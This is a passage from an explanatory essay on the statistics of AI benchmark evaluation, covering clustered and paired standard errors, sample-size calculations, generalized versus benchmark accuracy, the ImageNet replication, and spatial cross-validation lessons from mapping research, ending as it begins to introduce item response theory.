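The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in every row while the real spread more than tripled. The last column uses a bootstrap that resamples templates instead of single problems, which is closely related to the clustered standard error. It does much better but still falls short with only ten templates, which are too few to estimate well how much templates differ. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, Qiu drew 40 tasks from either one or two repositories. Intervals from resampling repositories contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one.

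In such cases ρ has to be estimated from data outside the test. Qiu used a pilot set of other questions, or the published results of ten earlier systems on SWE-bench, and widened the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. The intervals then contained the true share of right answers 93–98% of the time on the concentrated mathematics tests and 94–95% of the time on SWE-bench. The method failed for a measure that gives credit if any of 16 attempts succeeds, where the intervals contained the true score as little as 76% of the time.

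The correlation on SWE-bench was far smaller than on the mathematics templates, about 0.04 against 0.74. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random, a moderate loss. But picking repositories with equal chances also lowered the average score by three to four points because small repositories then counted for too much, and widening the interval does not correct this bias.

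### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A gets 80% and model B gets 77% on the same 500 questions. Treating the two scores as separate estimates, an analyst would add their variances:

√[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23)/500] = 2.6 points.

A gap of 3 points with a standard error of 2.6 could easily be luck. But this calculation ignores the fact that both models faced the same questions. If the set happened to be hard, it was hard for both. The full results might look like this:

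| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 370 | 30 |
| A wrong | 15 | 85 |

The models scored differently on only 45 of the 500 questions, or 9%. They tied on the other 455, which contribute nothing to the gap. The paired analysis uses the difference in score on each question, which is 1, 0 or −1. The variance of these differences is 0.09 − 0.03² = 0.0891, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.0891/500), or 1.3 points. The paired 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points and excludes zero, while the unpaired interval runs from −2.1 to 8.1.

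Miller calls this reduction in variance "free" because it requires no extra questions. It does require the results for each question, so if a developer publishes only totals, outsiders can do only the unpaired analysis. Miller asks developers to report the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores. When questions come in groups, the clustered formula applies to the differences in the same way.

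Pairing, or comparing two models on the same questions, removes the effect of difficulty that the models share, but not effects specific to one model on one question, such as a model having memorised that question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, treats these effects as a separate source of variance, the interaction between model and item. Pairing helps less when the two models have quite different strengths, because only one of them will be right on many questions.

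### How many questions a test needs

The same quantities tell an evaluator how large a test to build. She has to choose the smallest gap δ she wants to detect, the chance she'll accept of announcing a gap that isn't there (usually 5%), and the chance she wants of detecting a gap of size δ if it exists, called the power (usually 80%). Miller's formula is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²,

where V is the variance of the difference on a single question. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%.

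For models A and B, V is 0.0891 and δ is 0.03, so the test needs about 780 questions. The 500-question test was a little small. If the true gap is 3 points, a test with 500 questions will detect it about 61% of the time, so the evaluator above was somewhat lucky to find it.

| Gap to detect | Questions needed, paired | Questions needed, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 80% against 75% | 280 | 1,090 |
| 80% against 77% | 780 | 2,940 |
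| 80% against 79% | 7,060 | 25,600 |

The table keeps the share of split questions at 9%. Detecting a gap a third as large takes about nine times as many questions, because the number needed is roughly proportional to one over the square of the gap. All these figures are for independent questions. If the questions came in passages of five and the differences within a passage had a correlation of 0.3, the 780 questions needed would become about 1,710.

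In Miller's own example, which uses slightly different inputs, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. Many have far fewer. For a test with 198 questions and one answer to each, Miller's formula gives a smallest detectable gap of 13.2 points under plausible assumptions. Ten answers to each question reduce this to 7.5 points, which is still larger than most gaps that developers advertise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to consider this kind of power analysis when they choose a benchmark, before they spend money running it.

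### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Whether to include the uncertainty from which questions happened to be chosen depends on the claim being made. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) formally distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all potential questions like them.

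Miller's formula for the variance makes the difference easy to compute. For generalized accuracy both terms count. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so Var(x) drops out and only the randomness of the answers is left. With 200 questions and chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard errors are:

| Answers per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
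| 1 | 2.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.0 points |

An evaluator can estimate benchmark accuracy as precisely as she likes by repeating the same questions. But repetition soon stops improving her estimate of generalized accuracy, and only new questions can then make it more precise.

Besides GPQA-Diamond, NIST's staff ran their 22 language models on BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a test of knowledge in several languages). Their results for GPQA-Diamond follow this pattern. According to NIST, the usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, gives intervals for benchmark accuracy that are much too wide. The method is valid for generalized accuracy, but it gives wider intervals than necessary because collecting several answers per question would narrow them. Some pairs of models may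 differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so anyone reporting a "significant" difference on a leaderboard needs to state which accuracy it refers to.

#### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues also fit a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression that other fields have used for a long time. The Stanford chapter gives the basic form:

log-odds of a right answer = θ − β + γ.

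Here θ is the ability of the AI model, β the difficulty of the question and γ the interaction between the two. "Mixed" means that the analyst estimates some quantities individually and treats others as draws from a distribution. The question difficulties are the draws. In the Stanford version they come from a bell curve whose width the analyst estimates from the data. (Item response theory, a tool for choosing informative questions, uses closely related equations.)

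To get generalized accuracy, the analyst averages the predicted chance of success over the whole distribution of question difficulties, including questions nobody has written. If difficulties are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2, and there is no interaction, an AI model with an ability of 1.5 has an 82% chance of success on a question of average difficulty. Its accuracy over the universe is only 72%, because hard questions lower its chance of success more than easy ones raise it.

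On GPQA-Diamond, this method estimated generalized accuracy at about the same level as simple averages did, but with narrower intervals. The added precision depends on further assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of question difficulty. NIST bases its claim for the method on real and simulated data, and limits it to cases where the model is well specified. If half the questions in a universe were trivial and half impossible, a bell curve would describe their difficulty badly, and the narrow interval could be misleading.

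The fitted model also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The 22 models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables of data and one that asks whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but results varied a good deal between questions. The logic problems showed more variation between repeated answers and less between questions. By Miller's formula, repeated answers would be more worthwhile on the logic task, and new questions on the table task.

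### When the test is small

All the intervals so far, except Qiu's bootstrap interval, are an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This method relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many tests are too small for this approximation to be accurate. Expert questions are expensive. CUAD, a set of 510 labelled contracts, cost an estimated $2 million. Some categories of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, have fewer than three problems.

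The failure is easiest to see when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A model that gets 20 out of 20 questions right has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval runs from 100% to 100%. A model that gets 19 out of 20 right has an interval of 85% to 105%.

Bowyer and colleagues used simulations to measure how often different kinds of confidence interval contain a model's true accuracy. They drew true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 80,000 tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the questions many times, were also too narrow.

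For a single accuracy they recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval, from 1927, contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising. It uses the standard error each candidate accuracy would imply, which isn't zero when the score is perfect. With z = 1.96 and p the share of right answers, its ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)]/(1 + z²/n).

The 95% Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% for 20 right answers out of 20, and from 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20. The other option is a Bayesian interval. The evaluator starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. After she sees S right answers out of n, her beliefs about the accuracy follow a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 20 out of 20, this interval also starts at 84%.

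Uncertainty is harder to estimate when questions come in groups. In the simulations, only a Bayesian model in which each group has its own accuracy gave the right coverage on small tests. Neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error did. A Bayesian method also did best for paired comparisons.

The design of the simulations favours the Bayesian methods, though. In the single-model and grouped cases, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the prior distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which guarantees that its average coverage is correct. When they repeated the experiments with other distributions, its coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the standard intervals. They agree that the central limit theorem works well when its assumptions hold, but argue that nobody can say in advance how large a test is large enough, and that the replacement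 methods are as easy to compute.

For a single score on 100 independent questions, the normal approximation causes only a small error, since an interval with 92.5% coverage is about a tenth too narrow. Coverage was only 51% for Qiu's 100 problems, which came from ten templates. An evaluator with limited time should therefore check whether her questions fall into groups before she checks the normal approximation.

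### Questions that nobody drew at random

The main objection to this approach is that the wider universe of questions doesn't exist. People write benchmark questions or copy them from examinations, then throw out those that seem too easy, too vague or wrongly marked. Random selection was rare in the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed. If the writers' habits determined which questions went in, the score may be biased, and the standard error doesn't measure that bias.

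#### The ImageNet replication

The best-known test of the objection comes from image recognition. For years, researchers compared models by their accuracy on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidate photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to select the images that matched each label.

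Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points from the old test set to the new one. The best model on the old set scored 82.9% there, with a 95% interval of 82.5 to 83.2, and 72.2% on the new set. If the two sets had been random samples from one universe, the scores would have agreed to within about a point.

Recht and colleagues suspected the selection step. Each candidate image had a selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as a match for its label. The researchers made three test sets from the same pool, using a different selection rule for each, and removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

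| Rule for picking images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original set's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three rules sound reasonable and produced correctly labelled photographs. The accuracies still differed by 14 points, about the same as the spread among all the tested convolutional networks that came after AlexNet (2012). A standard error computed within any one of the sets would not have measured this difference between sets.

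The order of the models barely changed, however. AlexNet came 64th on the old set and 64th on the new one, and models with similar scores on the old set lost similar amounts. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model that would produce this pattern. Each image has a difficulty drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, each classifier has a skill s, and its accuracy is

Φ[(s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)],

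where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. A selection rule that lets in harder images raises μ and lowers every score, but the classifier with more skill stays ahead. They don't offer this as the true explanation. It has much in common with NIST's mixed model, and it suggests that comparisons between models can survive a biased choice of questions that ruins the absolute scores. Two language models with very different training may be a less favourable case, since a set of questions can suit one of them.

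#### Where the bias came from

Accuracy fell by 11.8 points under the first rule in the table, even though that rule matched the new images to the old ones on selection frequency. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces much of this drop to how Recht's team measured the frequencies.

Each measurement came from about ten workers, so it was noisy. Engstrom and colleagues explain the consequence with two piles of coins, one two-headed and one fair. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few of the fair coins will land heads every time. Someone who matches the piles on the number of heads will choose those coins, although they are still fair. Similarly, the raw Flickr pool contained many doubtful images, and some of them got a high measured frequency by luck. The original ImageNet images had already passed a filter, so an original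 image with the same measured frequency was probably a clearer picture.

In a simplified version of the process, the matched set is a mixture of a part that resembles the original set and a part that resembles the unfiltered pool. With n workers per image, the first part makes up a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set, where α and β describe the spread of frequencies in the pool. If α and β are both 2 and there are ten workers per image, 29% of the matched set resembles the unfiltered pool. Adding workers shrinks that share, but no finite number of workers reduces it to zero.

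Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image to 40 new workers. Recht's team had measured average frequencies of 71% for the old set and 73% for the new one. Engstrom's team measured 85.2% and 80.7%, so the new images were less clear. Reweighting the new set by these frequencies cut the average gap in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Frequencies based on 40 workers are still somewhat noisy, and a statistical model of that noise reduced the gap to 3.6 points, with an uncertainty of 1.5. The biased selection therefore accounts for about 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The rest might come from differences between workers that the model leaves out, from other changes in the images, or from years of tuning classifiers to the old test set.

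The episode supports the objection, because a careful team tried to draw a second sample from the same universe and ended up sampling from a different one. It also supports the usual reply that people can at least check the assumptions of an explicit model. Engstrom and colleagues found the bias by writing down how the images had been collected, including the noise, and working out what that procedure would produce. NIST similarly argues that mixed models' difficulty estimates can expose questionable items and that analysts can partly test the models' assumptions.

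However, a mixed model fitted to the answers on the original ImageNet could have described the difficulty of its images very well without predicting that accuracy would be 12 points lower on the next set. Collecting new images with new workers revealed that drop. An evaluator who reports an interval for generalized accuracy should therefore define the universe narrowly, as the questions that the same writers would have produced and kept under the same rules, and treat the interval's width as the minimum uncertainty for any broader universe. If the budget allows, a second set of questions from different writers will provide better evidence about the broader claim than any refinement of the formula.

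## Random test samples or held-out groups

A random test sample gives a fair estimate of a model's error over the population the sample came from. Many evaluators still distrust this estimate because a model may do well only on items that closely resemble its training data. They prefer to test on groups held out of the training data.

Map-makers have argued for years about whether a random test sample understates a model's error. They measure noise, soil or timber at some locations, fit a model to the measurements, and use it to predict the values everywhere else. Sometimes researchers have a complete map that they can treat as the truth, so they can draw thousands of samples from it and compare each estimated error with the real error. Evaluators of language models almost never know the real error, so mapping offers unusually direct evidence on this question.

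### Two thousand surveys of one city

Staab, Schady and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting traffic noise using land-use regression*, used the official road-noise map of Koblenz, a German city of about 114,000 people. The map gives a yearly average noise level for each of 1.05 million ten-metre squares. The levels range from 12.8 to 88.3 decibels, with a mean of 51.0 and a standard deviation of 11.1. They come from engineering software that simulates how traffic noise spreads rather than from measurements, but the experiment only needed a complete map.

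For each simulated survey, Staab and colleagues picked some of the squares, read off their noise levels and fitted a linear regression that predicted the noise from 21 features of the surroundings, such as the distance to the nearest motorway, the length of road nearby and the type of vegetation. They compared four designs: a simple random sample, a systematic grid, a sample stratified by 22 classes of land use, and a sample stratified by noise level in bands of five decibels. They ran each design at five sample sizes (50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 squares), with 100 random seeds for each combination, for a total of 2,000 surveys.

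The simple random and systematic samples represented the city well. Only two of the 500 systematic samples had a mean noise level significantly different from the city's at the 5% level. About 25 of 500 simple random samples would differ significantly by chance, so the systematic samples matched the city's mean more closely than simple random samples would.

The samples stratified by noise level were too loud on average. Staab and colleagues seem to have taken similar numbers of squares from each noise band, since they mention that the rarest bands might not have enough squares. Extreme noise levels, which are rare in Koblenz, were therefore common in these samples. Stratifying by land use raised the mean noise level only slightly. Weighting could have corrected both kinds of sample, as it did for the equal split of exam questions, but Staab and colleagues don't describe any.

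Both kinds of stratified sample produced a higher R² than the random and systematic samples. The average R² stayed at or above 0.78 when the strata were noise bands, and at or above 0.74 when they were land-use classes. But the samples stratified by noise level had larger residuals, which are the gaps between the true and predicted levels. Increasing the number of squares from 500 to 1,000 did not significantly change R², RMSE or mean absolute error.

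In all these comparisons, the same squares both fitted the model and tested it. This explains an otherwise odd result, which is that average accuracy got worse as the surveys got larger. A regression with 21 features can match the quirks of 50 squares much more easily than those of 1,000. Statisticians often correct for this with the adjusted R²,

1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1),

where p is the number of features. The model that Staab and colleagues finally chose used 1,000 squares and had an R² of 0.702, or 0.696 after adjustment. A survey with the same adjusted value would report an R² of 0.709 with 500 squares and 0.83 with 50. So the lack of change beyond 500 squares may only mean that overfitting had become negligible by then. It is weak evidence that the map itself had stopped improving.

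### Why R² can rise when the errors grow

The high R² of the samples stratified by noise level follows from the formula. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction in R² by the number of items gives

R² = 1 − RMSE²/s²,

where s is the standard deviation of the true values in the test sample. As with the four forest plots earlier, a more varied sample raises R² even if the errors stay the same.

R² can rise even when a model's errors grow, as an illustrative calculation for Koblenz shows. Noise levels in a random sample of the city's squares have a standard deviation of about 11.1 decibels, so a model with an RMSE of 7 decibels has an R² of 1 − 49/123, or 0.60. Suppose the evaluator instead takes equal numbers of squares from every noise band between 25 and 88 decibels, which raises the standard deviation to about 18. The model does worse on very loud and very quiet squares, so its RMSE rises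 to 8 decibels, but its R² also rises, to 1 − 64/324, or 0.80. The RMSE on this second sample would have to reach 11.4 decibels before R² fell to 0.60.

Someone who saw only the two R² values would conclude that the second survey had produced a much better model. RMSE avoids this mistake because it isn't divided by the variance of the test sample, but it still depends on which squares are sampled. If the model's errors are larger at the extremes, a sample with too many extreme squares overstates the RMSE for the whole city.

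Staab and colleagues noticed that the measures conflicted. For their final model they chose stratification by land use, which had a slightly lower R² than stratification by noise level but clearly smaller residuals. The choice was reasonable, but the errors they compared came from two different mixes of squares. They had the noise level of every square in Koblenz, so they could have tested all 2,000 models on the whole city and seen directly which design made the best map.

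### The case for leaving out whole districts

Testing a model on its own training data underestimates its error, so map-makers usually use cross-validation. They split the sample into parts, typically at random, fit the model to all but one part, and test it on the part left out. They repeat this until they have tested the model on every part.

Random splitting can overstate how well a model would work elsewhere when places close together tend to be alike, a property called spatial autocorrelation. A thousand squares in a city of 105 square kilometres are on average about 320 metres apart. Some of the features that Staab and colleagues used describe the area within 1,600 metres of a square, and circles of that radius around two points 320 metres apart share 87% of their area. A square left out at random therefore usually has neighbours in the training data with nearly the same features and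 often similar noise. A flexible model could score well on that square by reproducing its neighbours' values, even if it had learned nothing about how noise spreads that would apply in another town.

In a 2017 guide to cross-validation for structured data, Roberts and colleagues recommended leaving out whole blocks of data, so that the model has to predict an area with no training points in it. Ploton and colleagues applied this idea in 2020 to maps based on forest data from central Africa and found that the models predicted poorly (*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*).

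Staab and colleagues followed the 2017 guide. They tested their final model with random splits, then by leaving out one of Koblenz's 30 districts at a time, and then one of the 22 land-use classes at a time.

| Squares used for testing | R² | RMSE (decibels) | Mean absolute error (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training squares themselves | 0.702 | 6.25 | 4.24 |
| One square left out at a time | 0.683 | 6.46 | 4.35 |
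| A random half left out | 0.678 | 6.53 | 4.43 |
| One district left out at a time | 0.592 | 6.92 | 5.30 |
| One land-use class left out at a time | 0.536 | 6.27 | 4.74 |

The R² values seem to strongly support testing on held-out groups. The model explains 68% of the variation when the test leaves out single squares, 59% when it leaves out districts and 54% when it leaves out land-use classes. Some researchers in this field call a model robust if its R² falls by less than 0.15 under cross-validation. By that standard, this model is robust when the test leaves out districts (a fall of 0.11) but not when it leaves out land-use classes (a fall of 0.17).

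With land-use classes left out, the RMSE is 6.27 decibels, almost the same as on the training squares and lower than with single squares left out. Staab and colleagues report averages over the rounds of testing, so they probably computed each R² within a single land-use class, where noise levels vary less than in the whole city and the denominator in R² is therefore smaller. The R² of 0.536 and the RMSE of 6.27 suggest a typical spread of roughly 9 decibels within a class, against more than 11 in the full sample. Much of the fall in R² from 0.68 to 0.54 therefore seems to come from less varied test groups rather than larger errors.

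The results for districts are better evidence. Leaving out districts raised the RMSE by 7% and the mean absolute error by 22% compared with leaving out single squares. Staab and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to Rübenach, an outlying district with very loud motorways. When they left it out, the model had to extrapolate, that is, predict for conditions outside the range of its training data.

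### The case against

Wadoux, Heuvelink, de Bruin and Brus rejected spatial cross-validation in a 2021 paper, *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. All four later took part in a large experiment on the question, published in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022).

Their main argument is that test locations near training locations are not a flaw. Suppose an analyst wants the average error over all of Koblenz and draws her test squares at random. Some will be close to training squares, but so are many of the squares where the finished map needs predictions, and her sample contains them in roughly the right proportion. As with the exam bank, the random draw makes the estimate unbiased, whether or not errors at neighbouring squares are correlated. If she throws out the test squares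 near training data, she removes easy cases that are part of the city, and her estimate of the error becomes too high.

A second drawback of leaving out blocks is that the analyst tests models that are worse than the one she will publish. Each model in the cross-validation is trained without the data from an entire region, while the final model is trained on all the data.

De Bruin and colleagues acknowledge that the argument from random draws is limited because most map-makers have no probability sample. These map-makers combine data sets that different people collected for different purposes, so some regions have many points and others have few or none. Ordinary cross-validation on such data underestimates the error, because the model is usually most accurate where training points are dense, and most of the test points are there too. De Bruin and colleagues attribute this bias to the uneven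 sampling, not to the closeness of the points, so they try to correct it with weights.

For example, suppose that 90% of the sample points lie in a tenth of the country, and that a forest model's RMSE is 20 tonnes per hectare there and 40 everywhere else. Ordinary cross-validation would give an RMSE of √(0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 1,600), or 23 tonnes per hectare. The RMSE over the whole country is √(0.1 × 400 + 0.9 × 1,600), or 38 tonnes per hectare. Inverse-probability weighting raises the estimate to 38, provided the analyst can estimate each point's unknown chance of selection from the density of points around it.

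#### Testing the estimates against a known error

De Bruin and colleagues treated existing maps of forest biomass and soil carbon in western Europe as the truth. They drew 100 samples of about 5,000 points under each of five sampling designs and fitted random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They could then calculate each model's real error over the entire map and compare it with the estimates from several kinds of cross-validation. For blocked cross-validation, they divided the points into ten compact regions and left out one region at a time.

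| How the sample points were spread | Ordinary estimate of RMSE | Blocked estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, or on a grid | Close | Too high | Close |
| Moderately clustered | Too low | Too high | Less biased |
| Strongly clustered, without large gaps | Too low | Too high | Still too low, but less biased |
| Strongly clustered, with large gaps | Much too low | Closest, but still biased | Much too low |

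For points spread at random or on a grid, the ordinary and weighted estimates were nearly always within 10% of the real error, so a random test does not understate it. The blocked estimates, which come from tests on held-out blocks, overstated the error in all 100 samples.

Weighting worked well in the moderately clustered design, where half the points fell in a fifth of the study area, and de Bruin and colleagues recommend it for such data. It still left a good deal of bias in the strongly clustered design, where 90% of the points fell in a tenth of the area.

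The design with large gaps used the layout of Ploton and colleagues' central African data, moved to Europe and stretched to fit. This left most of the map far from any sample point, and weighting can't help there because the gaps contain no points to weight. Blocked cross-validation came closest to the real error, so leaving out blocks makes sense for the layout that Ploton and colleagues faced, although the blocked estimates of RMSE for biomass were still slightly too low. De Bruin and colleagues warn that the method can work only if the held-out blocks happen to be about as hard to predict as the areas without data, and that an analyst can't tell how large the blocks should be. They would rather collect more data or leave the unsampled areas off the map.

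Some caution is warranted because de Bruin and colleagues were testing their own proposals against a method they had already criticized in print. They also admit that the maps they used as the truth are smoother than real forests and soils, which makes prediction easier, but they see no reason why this would change the direction of the biases. They have published their data and code.

### Two different populations

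Much of the disagreement goes away once each side specifies the population for which it wants to estimate the error. Suppose a model's average error is 4 decibels at the 70% of a city's locations that are close to a training point, 6 decibels at the other 30%, and 8 decibels in a neighbouring town with no training points.

A random test sample of the city gives an estimated error of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6 decibels, which is correct for the city but far too low for the town. A held-out test that uses only locations away from the training points gives about 6 decibels, which overstates the error for the mapped city and still understates it for the town, a new area.

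Staab and colleagues wanted a model that described Koblenz, where they had complete data, but they also used it to predict noise in the surrounding Rhine valley, an area almost nine times as large with very little noise data. For a map of Koblenz, the random splits give the better estimate of error, a mean absolute error of about 4.4 decibels. For the valley, the district test's 5.3 decibels is more relevant, although a river town may differ from Koblenz more than one district of Koblenz differs from the rest. They also calculated the error at buildings, where people are exposed to the noise, and found 3.84 decibels. The same model has at least three defensible error figures, depending on whether the reader cares about land in the city, buildings, or places with no data.

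Staab and colleagues conclude that analysts should use several kinds of cross-validation together, since each tests a different sort of transfer. Another approach, which de Bruin and colleagues credit to Milà and colleagues, adjusts the test to the intended use. The analyst chooses what to leave out so that the test points are as far from the training points as the places she wants to predict are. She leaves out little more than the test point itself if the map covers only well-sampled ground, but a wide area around each test point if the map extends into regions without samples. She must know in advance where people will use the model.

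### How much the sampling design matters

The 2,000 surveys of Koblenz could not show which sampling design makes the best map, because each model was judged on its own training points. Other researchers have varied the sampling design while testing every model against the same large population. Their results suggest that the design matters a good deal when data are scarce but very little when they are plentiful.

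Schmidinger, Schröter and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of training sample size, sampling design and prediction model*, mapped the acidity, clay and organic carbon of a 51-hectare field in eastern Germany. From 250 real soil samples, they simulated 100 plausible versions of the field for each soil property, so they knew the value everywhere and could test each model on the whole field. They compared simple random training samples with two designs that spread the points over the range of the features, such as soil moisture and altitude. With five training points, the typical RMSE was about 17% higher for simple random samples than for the other two designs, but with 100 points it was only 0.8% higher.

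Wadoux, Brus and Heuvelink found similar results over a much larger area in *Sampling design optimization for soil mapping with random forest* (2019). Their population was 19,790 measurements of soil carbon from 23 European countries, and they used a computer search to find the training sets that gave the lowest error. With 100 points, the mean squared error was about 10% lower than with a simple random sample (about 5% lower in RMSE). With 1,000 points, the differences between designs were negligible. The search requires soil carbon measurements at every candidate location, so it is useful only for thinning an existing network of sampling locations. Among the designs that a surveyor could use in a new area, spreading the points evenly over the range of the features did best, but with 100 points its mean squared error was less than 2% below that of a simple random sample.

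The two teams disagree about Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of every feature into slices and tries to take one point from each. Wadoux and colleagues found it no better than a simple random sample, whereas Schmidinger and colleagues found it clearly better, especially with few points. The results may differ partly because Wadoux's team mapped a continent with 197 features and Schmidinger's team mapped a single field with six. Still, Schmidinger and colleagues say the inconsistent results across studies need an explanation.

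Wadoux and colleagues also repeated their random split into training and test data many times, with about 4,000 measurements in the test set, far more than most researchers have. The error estimates from single splits varied so much that the ranges for all the sampling designs overlapped. A researcher who compared two designs on one split could easily have picked the worse one. Wadoux and colleagues suspect that some earlier findings in favour of Latin hypercube sampling arose this way.

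#### Systematic samples

A systematic grid is the usual alternative to a random draw when the population is an area of land. Kangas, Myllymäki and Packalen (2025), in *The effect of sampling design in model-based small area estimation*, simulated the timber volume in 231,824 squares of forest and drew 500 samples of 1,000 squares under each design. They fitted models to each sample and estimated the average volume in small areas of about 12 or 59 hectares. Systematic sampling lowered the RMSE by 0.1% to 2.2% compared with simple random sampling.

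They also tried stratified samples with Neyman's allocation, which put most of the plots in dense forest. This improved the estimates for the areas with the most timber but made them worse elsewhere. For a linear model, the average RMSE rose by 2% to 15%. Estimated averages for the whole forest were also often biased, because the models did not account for the plots' unequal chances of selection. Even with the extra plots, the models badly underestimated the timber in the areas that had the most. A forester searching for those areas might still choose this design, but the systematic sample is better for getting consistent results everywhere.

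Schweiger, Garthen and colleagues (2026), in *How to optimally allocate sampling effort in experimental ecology*, studied a simpler problem: how a response such as plant growth depends on one condition such as temperature. They simulated six shapes of response curve, took 6 to 96 measurements of each, and compared the fitted curve with the true one at 1,000 evenly spaced points. Evenly spaced measurements generally gave the most accurate curve, but if the curve was complicated and the researcher already knew its shape, concentrating measurements on the peaks and steep parts could help.

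Their experiment also shows how much a conclusion can depend on the measure of accuracy. Repeating measurements at the same temperatures, instead of using more temperatures, made the curve less accurate in 94% of the cases they tested when they used R², but in only 39% when they used RMSE. Their R² was the squared correlation between predicted and true values, which differs from the version used for Koblenz. Squared correlation ignores constant errors, so a model whose predictions were all exactly ten units too high would get a perfect score. Schweiger and colleagues also reported RMSE and a third measure partly because of this weakness.

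A systematic or evenly spread sample is a sensible default for choosing test items on a map, as long as the grid doesn't line up with a repeating pattern in the landscape. But once the sample is large, the gain over a random draw is often only a percent or two. In Koblenz, testing on held-out districts instead of random squares raised the mean absolute error by about a fifth. An evaluator with plenty of data should therefore decide which places she wants to make a claim about before she decides how to spread the points.

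### When test questions resemble the training data

The same problem occurs with language models, but what matters is similarity between questions instead of distance on a map. GSM-Symbolic, the pool of mathematics problems that Qiu used, is a clear example because two variants of one template can have the same structure and differ only in details such as the numbers.

Suppose a developer trains a model on half the variants of every template and tests it on a random sample of the other half. Every test problem then shares a template with problems in the training data. Say the model solves 95% of new variants when it has trained on their template, and 70% when it hasn't. Its accuracy on the random sample will be 95%. If the developer holds out whole templates instead, the measured accuracy will be about 70%.

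Which figure is correct depends on the problems the model will be used for. A company whose staff do the same few kinds of calculation, all covered in training, can expect 95% accuracy. A tutoring service whose pupils bring in new kinds of problem should expect something closer to 70%. If 40% of the problems follow familiar templates and the rest are new, the accuracy will be 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80%.

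Developers face a similar choice when they test coding agents. If an agent is trained on past bug fixes from 20 software projects, a random sample of other bugs from those projects shows how well it would help the people who maintain them. A business that wants to use the agent on its own private code needs a test on projects outside the training data. Even that test may overestimate the agent's performance if the held-out projects are popular open-source programs and the company's code is old and unusual, just as the held-out blocks in Europe could be easier to predict than the places with no data.

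Map-makers know where their training points are, but an outside evaluator of a language model usually can't see the training data, so she doesn't know which test questions closely resemble something in it. Writing new questions after training ends rules out exact copies, but the new questions may still follow templates that appear in the training data. A developer with access to the data could search it for close matches to each test question and report accuracy separately for questions with and without them. Users could then weight the two figures by how much of their own work is likely to resemble the training data.

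## Choosing the most informative questions

An evaluator who grades a random sample of the exam bank could have guessed most of the results. The model gets 95% of the easy questions right, so grading one more of them rarely changes her estimate much. Some researchers argue that she should choose the questions she will learn the most from, and that about a hundred of these can replace thousands. Designers of educational tests have chosen questions this way since at least the 1980s.

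### Item response theory

Most of these methods start from item response theory, a statistical model that gives each question a difficulty and each AI model an ability. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use the two-parameter version, in which the chance of a right answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ and b are the ability and difficulty from the Stanford chapter's equation, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When a = 1, this is the Stanford chapter's equation without the interaction term. The analyst estimates a and b from a table showing which questions each earlier model got right. She can then estimate a new model's ability from its answers to only some of the questions.

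The Fisher information measures how much a question adds to the precision of that estimate:

I = a²P(1 − P).

Take a question with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 1.

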